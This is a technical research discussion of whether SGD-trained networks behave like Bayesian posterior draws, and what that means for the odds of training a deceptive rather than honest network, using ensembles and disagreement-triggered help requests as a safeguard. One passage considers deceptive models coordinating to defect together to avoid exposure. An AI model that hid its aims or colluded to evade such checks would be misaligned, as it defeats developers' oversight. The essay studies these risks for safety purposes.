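Training still matters a great deal, because it eliminates networks that predict badly. Once only accurate ones remain, the chance that a frozen posterior draw is deceptive depends only on r, the prior weight of deceptive networks divided by that of honest ones:

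q = r ÷ (1 + r)

The chance of getting a deceptive network is about 1% if r is 0.01 and 50% if r is 1. If r is 2^100, the value to which Christiano gave a significant probability, the chance of getting an honest network is about one in 10^30. Hubinger argues that almost any aim would lead a network to behave well in training. This is in effect an argument that r is large, since each such aim adds some volume to the deceptive side.

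However, exact agreement is a strong condition. Suppose the deceptive network predicts worse by a billionth of a bit per token, perhaps because it uses some of its capacity for planning. Over ten trillion tokens the difference adds up to 10,000 bits, which would multiply the odds in favour of the honest network by 2^10,000 and outweigh even Christiano's ratio. An equally small advantage for the deceptive network would have the opposite effect. We don't know whether SGD responds to such small differences as an exact posterior would, so this argument is weaker for real training than for Bayesian learning.

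The result also depends on whether training resembles a draw from the posterior, where the total weight of deceptive functions matters, or a search for the MAP hypothesis, where only the function with the most weight matters. Suppose one honest function has 2% of the posterior and 980 deceptive functions have 0.1% each. The MAP hypothesis is then honest, but a draw is deceptive 98% of the time. If instead one honest function has 40% and one deceptive function has 60%, the MAP hypothesis is deceptive, but a draw is honest 40% of the time.

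### Following the most probable hypothesis

Michael Cohen said in the February 2021 discussion that error bounds for full Bayesian prediction are logarithmic in the prior weight of the truth, but those for MAP prediction are "just inverse in the prior weight".

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove bounds of this kind for the minimum description length (MDL) principle. MDL selects the hypothesis that minimizes the length of its own description plus the length of the data's description given that hypothesis. If a hypothesis's description length is the negative logarithm of its prior weight, this is the MAP hypothesis. If the truth is in the class, MDL predictions almost surely converge to the true probabilities, so the learner eventually stops making serious errors. But the total error can be exponentially larger than for the Bayesian mixture,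 even when every hypothesis is a coin with a different bias.

*Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* adds that the error has no finite cap for hypotheses with continuous parameters, such as a network's weights, though under further assumptions it grows only logarithmically with time. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* compares the Bayesian mixture to a very large weighted committee, which learns quickly even from classes of hypotheses on which MDL is slow but needs more computation.

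Poland and Hutter regard fitting a neural network with a complexity penalty, and then using only that network, as an approximate search for the MDL hypothesis. They call the corresponding form of prediction static MDL. In their theorems, though, the learner selects a hypothesis again after every observation. A frozen network is selected only once, so even the weak bound of order 1/w doesn't apply to it.

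### Whether SGD approximates the average

Cohen pointed out in 2021 that the method in the imitation paper controls mesa-optimizers through error bounds, and that neural networks have no such bounds. Cohen suggested that if perfect Bayesians turned out to be safe and neural networks did not, the problem would seem to be one that goes away with more intelligence.

Hubinger disagreed with that description and thought the problem would go away because of a less efficient training process. In Hubinger's view, exact Bayesian learning takes so much computation that developers with any amount of computing power would get more out of something like SGD. SGD is a local search that adjusts one network step by step and never compares a large population of candidates, so an analysis that assumes such a population may not apply. Christiano had a similar concern, that searching for a neural network resembles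 searching for a MAP estimate and that efficient algorithms will mostly run one hypothesis at a time.

Kosoy disagreed, seeing no sharp division between SGD and Bayesian methods. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian learning, in the sense that it needs few examples to predict well under some sufficiently rich prior. She accepted that it would be difficult to prove this for a given algorithm and to add confidence thresholds that make the algorithm safe.

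Hubinger agreed that SGD must be doing something approximately Bayesian at some level, but replied that this does not necessarily give error bounds. If SGD returns something like the MAP hypothesis under a preference for simplicity, it is hard to see how to get from that single hypothesis to the several most probable models that Cohen's method needs.

Kosoy's definition supports a claim about average performance, since an algorithm that learns from few examples predicts well on further examples of the same kind. But a deceptive network also predicts well until it defects, so the bound on deception needs the further step of thresholds and multiple hypotheses. A weakness in Hubinger's picture is that, in the experiments on small classifiers, repeated runs of SGD ended at many different functions, often with probabilities close to the posterior's. That looks more like sampling from the posterior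 than finding one MAP hypothesis. This doesn't help the bound much, because each run still produced a single frozen network.

Cohen preferred to avoid the problem by using learning algorithms with proven error bounds, such as gated linear networks, which learn without backpropagation (the usual method of calculating how each weight affects the loss). Hubinger agreed with the general point but was unsure whether gated linear networks would help.

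### Training several networks

Kosoy proposed a more direct remedy, which is to run SGD several times from different random starting weights, or with extra noise. If each run finds something like a MAP hypothesis, the runs together might produce several of the most probable ones. Machine learning researchers already train and average networks this way, and call the result a deep ensemble.

Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, argue that such an ensemble is often closer to the exact Bayesian average than methods that are called Bayesian. Researchers usually have enough computation for only 10 to 100 networks, which must represent a space with millions of dimensions. Networks from the same basin make similar predictions, so a second one adds little. Training from different starting points adds more because the runs tend to end in different basins.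 The networks need not be posterior draws, and with so few of them, exact draws might even be a poor choice because some would be redundant.

A test on a small regression problem compared an ensemble of 50 networks with a reference made from 5,000 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples. Adding networks brought the ensemble much closer to the reference, while adding samples to a one-basin method hardly helped. On corrupted images, ensembles also matched the reference better than the one-basin method did. That reference came from the sampling project whose reliability Bushnaq disputes, so this comparison shows that two approximations agree fairly well, not that either is exact.

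An ordinary ensemble gives its members fixed, equal weights. If developers instead updated the weights by Bayes' rule while the ensemble was in use, dominance would apply. With 50 members, each starting at 1/50, the ensemble's total log-loss would exceed that of the best member by at most log₂(50), or about 5.6 bits. Training has already narrowed the candidates to 50 networks, so this bound is far smaller than the billions of bits it might take to specify one network among all possible parameter settings. Realizability then means that at least one of the 50 is honest.

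The members are unlikely to be perfect predictors, so eliminating each one at its first mistake would probably eliminate them all. Shalev-Shwartz describes a rule that instead reduces a member's weight after every error and makes each prediction by drawing a member at random according to these weights. Its expected number of errors exceeds the best member's by at most √(0.5 × ln n × T) for n members and T predictions. For 50 members and a million predictions, the bound is about 1,400 extra errors.

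Cohen's approach of asking for help when models disagree could reduce the risk further, because a single honest network would be enough to trigger a request. If each training run independently had a one-half chance of producing an honest network, the chance that ten runs all produced deceptive ones would be one in 1,024.

Hubinger doubted that the networks would be independent. Hubinger argued that there is strong evidence that networks from the same basic training process behave in highly correlated ways, and that the variation between them seems to shrink as they get larger. In the extreme case, the architecture and training data determine whether the result is deceptive, so all ten runs turn out the same way. The chance that every member is deceptive is then one in two, the same as for a single network. Wilson and Izmailov's results measure how much networks differ on test points and corrupted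 images. Networks could differ there while sharing an aim, so the results don't show whether deception would be independent across networks.

Even ten deceptive networks would expose one another if they turned at different times, because those that had not yet turned would still be predicting correctly. The danger is that they turn together, and one participant in the 2021 discussion suggested that deceptive models might coordinate because their aims partly overlap. Such a model might rather let another deceptive model take control than accept a tiny chance of doing so itself and a large chance that the developers end the experiment. Cohen thought that few models would reason this way, because a world shaped by another model's aims would probably contain little that the first one valued. This answer is more convincing for hypotheses drawn from a universal prior than for networks with the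 same architecture and training data, which are more likely to be alike.

Running several networks also takes more compute. Christiano estimated that Kosoy's method for deciding when to ask would multiply the compute needed for each prediction by about ε/δ, the ratio of the prior weight on deceptive models to the prior weight on the true model. A factor of ten might be tolerable for some uses, but a factor of 2^100 would make the method impossible to run.

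Kosoy replied that an efficient algorithm needn't run every hypothesis, as long as it doesn't miss the true one. A deceptive hypothesis must represent both its own false prediction and the true outcome, using a limited amount of computation. Kosoy therefore hoped for a principle by which a learner that finds a hypothesis also finds any other hypothesis that the first one's computation has found, though she did not know how to prove it. She also suggested that developers could test individual predictions by training a second network to make the opposite prediction and comparing how quickly the two networks converged, or how large their weights became. If the opposite prediction were nearly as easy to learn, the original one would be in doubt.

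Christiano was not convinced that anyone knew how to write such an algorithm. A deceptive hypothesis only has to consider a few possibilities, perhaps by reasoning about what kinds of hypothesis there are, while the learner has to maintain a range of hypotheses broad enough to include the true one.

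## Whether evidence for one sense supports the other

Papers sometimes list evidence for the two senses side by side. A paragraph on related work in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) opens with the question "Are deep neural networks Bayesian predictors?" It cites work that treats in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference and, a few sentences later, work that uses Gaussian processes to estimate a posterior over networks. Both are relevant to the question, but a reader could easily take evidence for one sense as support for the other.

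An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the claim by the ratio of those two probabilities. If an experiment has a 90% chance of success when the claim is true and a 30% chance when it is false, success triples the odds. If the chance is 90% in both cases, success leaves the odds unchanged.

### Four systems

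The two senses can be true or false in any combination, as these examples show.

| | Averages over tasks in its context | Does not average over tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Training picks networks as a posterior would** | A small sequence model drawn from the exact posterior, given millions of records of coin tosses | An image classifier found by drawing random weights until one setting fits every training image |
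| **Training does not** | The sequence model with the lowest loss, found by an optimiser that gives the same result on every run | An image classifier trained by gradient descent on 30 images |

The method in the top right cell, which researchers call guess and check, produces an exact sample from the posterior. The classifier receives one image at a time, so it has no context from which to infer a task.

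For the bottom left cell, suppose a developer starts every training run from the same weights and uses the same batches in the same order. Every run then ends at the same network, whereas a posterior would spread probability over many networks. That network can still match the Bayesian mixture closely. Wakayama and Suzuki prove their bound on the Bayes gap for whichever network has the lowest loss on the training prompts, however it was found.

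The coin model in the top left cell satisfies both senses, provided some of the available networks can count heads. With millions of records, nearly all the posterior probability is on networks that forecast about 0.89 after two heads. The example in the bottom right cell comes from *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), which found that with very little data, gradient descent picks networks that generalise better than random ones that fit the data equally well.

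So neither sense implies the other. Evidence for one could still raise the probability of the other if the two tend to be true together.

### What a small Bayes gap shows about training

A small Bayes gap means that the network's loss is close to its minimum, which shows that training worked. Developers use SGD because it reaches low loss, and they would expect it to do so whether or not it resembles a posterior draw. A small gap is therefore about as likely in either case, so it provides almost no evidence about how training selects among networks that fit equally well.

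Repeating the measurement with new random seeds doesn't help much. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* repeated its experiment on hidden Markov models with five seeds, and the five error curves nearly overlapped, which is good evidence that the result wasn't an accident. But all networks with almost no gap must make almost the same predictions in common contexts, so the curves would overlap under any reliable training method.

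A better test uses contexts that contribute almost nothing to the training loss. In *Learning Source Structure*, a transformer learned to predict sequences in which each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values that evolved independently of each other. The researchers then scrambled the symbols, which destroyed the independence. The exact Bayesian predictor for the training sources can't represent the scrambled ones. In one version of the test, it lost 2.299 bits per token more than a predictor that knew the true source, and the transformer lost 2.309 more. Over a thousand tokens, losing an extra two bits per token means giving the sequence a probability some 2^2,000 times lower than the true source does, so training would never have included a sequence like it.

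In another test, the source changed partway through the sequence. The Bayesian calculation implied that replacing both components would add 0.345 bits to the loss, twice as much as replacing one. The transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits.

Low training loss did not guarantee these results, because two networks can have the same Bayes gap and behave quite differently in contexts absent from training, as the coin networks with the star symbol did. Here, training produced networks that extended the Bayesian calculation to unfamiliar data, which suggests a bias towards networks that use one rule throughout. A posterior over networks could have that bias, but SGD could also have it for other reasons. Nobody has calculated which networks the posterior would favour in these experiments, so the results are stronger evidence for a bias towards regular behaviour than for the training sense in particular.

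### What classifiers show about contexts

Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and the Bayesian posterior mostly selected the same classifiers. This is evidence for selection by training, but by itself it doesn't make the in-context sense any more or less likely. Their classifiers had no tasks to infer from a context, so the result would be equally likely if no network had ever averaged over tasks in a context.

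Even if training sampled perfectly from a posterior, the resulting network would not do Bayesian inference within a context if its architecture could not average over tasks. In one task from *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, the network must infer a one-to-one mapping from examples. A transformer matched the exact posterior's uncertainty, but a simpler network without attention did not. On the hidden Markov models, an LSTM's uncertainty differed from the exact posterior's by 0.411 bits on average, and that of Mamba, a more recent type of sequence model, differed by 0.024 bits.

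The evidence from classifiers is also less settled than Mingard and colleagues' results suggest. Pakman and colleagues describe two earlier tests that disagreed. In one, guess and check produced classifiers that generalised worse than those trained by SGD, but the test used at most 32 training examples because the method takes too long with more. The other test used much more data and applied techniques from molecular dynamics to estimate how much of the weight space generalises well. In that test, most networks that fitted the training set usually generalised about as well as those trained by SGD, or better.

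Pakman and colleagues studied the range in between, using 30, 300 and 600 training images. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so the possible networks were finite in number but far too many to list. They estimated how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy with a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time and avoided combinations it had already visited often. They could then work out how common each combination was from how much avoidance it took to visit them all equally often. Across three architectures and two sets of images, the advantage of gradient descent over a random draw generally shrank as the training set grew.

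In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove that, in a simple setting, guess and check generalises worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. They also prove that gradient descent can do better than guess and check as width increases. Large language models have an enormous amount of training data and are both wide and deep, so these findings have conflicting implications for them. The findings are also about accuracy, and two equally accurate methods can choose different networks.

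### The argument from simplicity

The best argument for a link between the two senses is based on simplicity. If training picks networks as a posterior would, it favours simple functions, because they take up more of the weight space. Averaging over tasks is the simplest way to reach low loss on text from many sources, so training will usually find a network that does this. A model that is Bayesian in the training sense should therefore usually be Bayesian in the in-context sense too.

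The second step is an extra premise that neither sense includes. *Learning Source Structure* treats the architecture as a prior over predictors and expresses a similar idea as extra loss during training, which grows with the complexity of the Bayesian mixture over tasks under that prior. As in Bushnaq's bound, if networks close to the mixture make up a share 2^-C of the prior, a learner that averages over networks accumulates only about C bits more loss than the mixture over the whole of training. With C equal to one million and ten million training sequences, that is 0.1 bits per sequence.

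This version needs only enough data to outweigh the complexity penalty, but it predicts only a small average gap, which any successful training method would produce. The stronger premise, that averaging is the simplest way to achieve a small gap, matters because it predicts what a network does in rare contexts.

For the bag of coins, averaging is simpler than memorising. There are 1,048,576 possible records of 20 tosses, and a network could in principle store a separate forecast for each. The exact mixture can be computed from the lead alone, which is the number of heads minus the number of tails. A network that computes its forecast this way will also give the right forecast for records that never appeared in training.

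Besides memorising, another alternative is a majority rule that forecasts 0.9 when heads are ahead, 0.1 when tails are ahead, and 0.5 when they are level. It follows the more probable coin and averages only when the evidence is exactly balanced. After one head, it forecasts 0.9 where the mixture forecasts 0.82. Such errors add up to only about 0.06 bits per record, however long the record is, because the lead soon becomes large.

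If the majority rule is also simpler for the network, with 2^20 times the prior weight of the exact mixture, the posterior will favour it until the data provide 20 bits of evidence against it, which takes about 330 records. After a million records, the evidence against it is about 60,000 bits, enough to outweigh even a much larger prior advantage. So the premise can be false when there is little data and become true as more is added.

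A shortcut that fails only on a rare kind of text loses bits only when such text comes up. Even though language models have plenty of data overall, such a shortcut could survive training for the same reason that the majority rule survives the first few hundred records.

Averaging can also be hard to compute. One source in *Learning Source Structure* used a hidden table to assign 16 labels to pairs of values, and the table changed with every sequence. There are 16 factorial such tables, or about 21 trillion, and the exact mixture sums over all of them. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers had losses 0.134 and 0.143 bits per token higher than a predictor given the source. A simpler Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs had a similar excess of 0.124 bits. Eight-layer transformers with more training reduced the excess to 0.040, close to the exact mixture's 0.038. The two-layer networks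 may have learned the simpler calculation because it was simpler, or because they couldn't do the full one.

A direct test of the premise is harder to find. The formula that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to transformers relies on a preference for simple predictors, and it fits well. But both of its candidates, the memorising predictor and the generalising one, average over tasks, so the experiments show which prior a network adopts but can't show that averaging beat something like the majority rule. Wurgaft and colleagues also assume a link between a program's compressed size and its difficulty for a transformer, which they describe as a crucial limitation. Testing the premise would require measuring how much of the network's own prior is taken up by networks that average over tasks, and how much by shortcuts with nearly the same loss.

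### When a departure counts in favour

If the majority rule has the larger prior weight, the training sense predicts that a network trained on 100 records will follow that rule. If the network does, it departs from the in-context optimum, which is evidence against the in-context sense for that network. The same departure is also evidence for the training sense if other accounts of training make it less likely.

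The regression transformers behave like ridge regression before they memorise their tasks, so the simpler predictor comes first. A posterior that favours simplicity would lead researchers to expect this order, but the order is only weak evidence for the training sense because it would not be very surprising otherwise. Carroll and colleagues point out that many learning systems, including deep linear networks and image models, move from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, and that each system has its own notion of complexity. The account based on kernel regression also gives the same order without two competing solutions.

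A match with the mixture and a departure from it at the same point in training can't both support the training sense, because if one raises its odds, the other must lower them. Researchers therefore have to work out in advance which outcome the posterior makes more likely, and preferably how much data the change should take.

Lavie and colleagues come closer to this than most. Their theory predicted that the posterior would switch from uniform attention to copying, which is the right answer, at about 300 training sequences. Both a Langevin sampler and the networks trained with Adam followed the predicted curves closely. A prediction of where the switch happens could fail much more easily than a prediction that simple solutions come first, so its success is better evidence.

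Two features of the study restrict what it shows about the two senses. First, in the limit that Lavie and colleagues analyse, the most probable attention pattern is also the one that gradient descent would reach with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The agreement between the theory and the results of training with Adam therefore doesn't show whether training samples from a posterior or only minimises a penalised loss. Second, every sequence followed the same copying rule, so the network had no latent task to infer. The study tests a Bayesian account of how the attention needed for in-context learning forms, but not whether the network averages over tasks.

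### Experiments that could tell the accounts apart

A discriminating experiment would use synthetic sequences from a known set of tasks, so that researchers could calculate the exact mixture. They would train many networks from different random starting weights and keep those that make almost the same predictions in ordinary training contexts. They would freeze the weights of these networks, test them in contexts that were rare or absent in training, and group them by behaviour. They would compare how often SGD produced each group with its estimated share of the posterior.

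The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the number of runs. Suppose the posterior puts 70% of its weight on networks that keep averaging in unfamiliar contexts, while under a rival account SGD produces such networks half the time. Finding 7 of them in 10 runs would favour the posterior by only 2.3 to one, whereas finding 700 in 1,000 runs would favour it by about 2^119 to one.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports the most extensive set of runs on transformers. Yang and Park trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. The training data consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, with each city represented only by a string of characters. They then fine-tuned every network on a new task, giving the angle between two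 lines that each joined a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, all four cities came either from the Americas or from the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed the two regions.

The networks' final losses before fine-tuning were all within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 of the 278 networks scored 0.30 or more, and two of those were among the 27 with the lowest loss, about as many as expected by chance. Accuracy on new questions within one region did not identify the 15 either. Networks that perform similarly on their training distribution can therefore perform very differently elsewhere, depending on the random seed.

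Yang and Park also tried to transfer the ability from a good network to two poor ones. Training the poor networks to copy the good one's predictions on ordinary training text raised agreement on the most likely next token from 81% to 83–84%, but did not improve accuracy on the mixed questions. Copying the good network's internal representation of the cities raised that accuracy to 0.27 and 0.28. Matching predictions on ordinary text, at least to that degree, did not make the networks alike in other respects.

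This comes close to the first half of the experiment. It gives the frequency of an unusual kind of network, 15 in 278 or 5.4%, but not the posterior share of such networks. The result would support the training sense if that share were about 5%, and would count heavily against it if the share were 50%. Yang and Park also compared the networks after fine-tuning had changed their weights, so frozen networks might not show the same differences in unfamiliar contexts.

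### Estimating the posterior share

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) starts from a trained network and moves its weights in random directions until its predictions have changed by a set amount. These distances give an estimate of the volume of weights that behave alike. Most random directions miss the few flat ones, along which the weights can move a long way, so a simple average underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often.

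For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated chance of drawing such a network at random is one in 10^360,000,000. An error of one part in a million in that exponent would change the estimate by a factor of 10^360. Testing whether SGD finds two networks at rates that match their posterior odds would require far more precision, unless the errors for similar networks happened to cancel.

The method can still detect large differences. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another to also do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the second generalised worse and had a smaller estimated volume. Scherlis and Belrose think it is "likely false" that real training draws samples from the exact posterior. They prefer a weaker hypothesis in which training selects between basins according to volume but does not follow the posterior within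 each basin. They also propose estimating SGD's own probability of producing a given behaviour, without thousands of runs, by estimating the volume of starting weights from which SGD reaches it.

Measuring the volume around one network isn't enough, however. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a kind of solution can have a large total volume even if each solution of that kind has a small one. Suppose one deceptive solution takes up 10^-20 of the weight space, and each of a million honest solutions takes up 10^-22. Together, the honest solutions take up 10,000 times as much space as the deceptive one, even though each takes up only a hundredth as much.

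Pakman and colleagues' random walk avoids this problem because it counts all the networks of a given kind at once. It also works on networks of about the right size for a first experiment. Researchers could apply it to a tiny sequence model trained on coin tosses and, instead of test accuracy, measure how close the model comes to the exact mixture on rare records, such as ten heads followed by ten tails. The count would show what share of the low-loss networks average over tasks on those records and what share use a shortcut. The argument from simplicity needs this premise and currently lacks it. A thousand ordinary training runs on the same model would then show whether SGD finds the two kinds in the same proportions.
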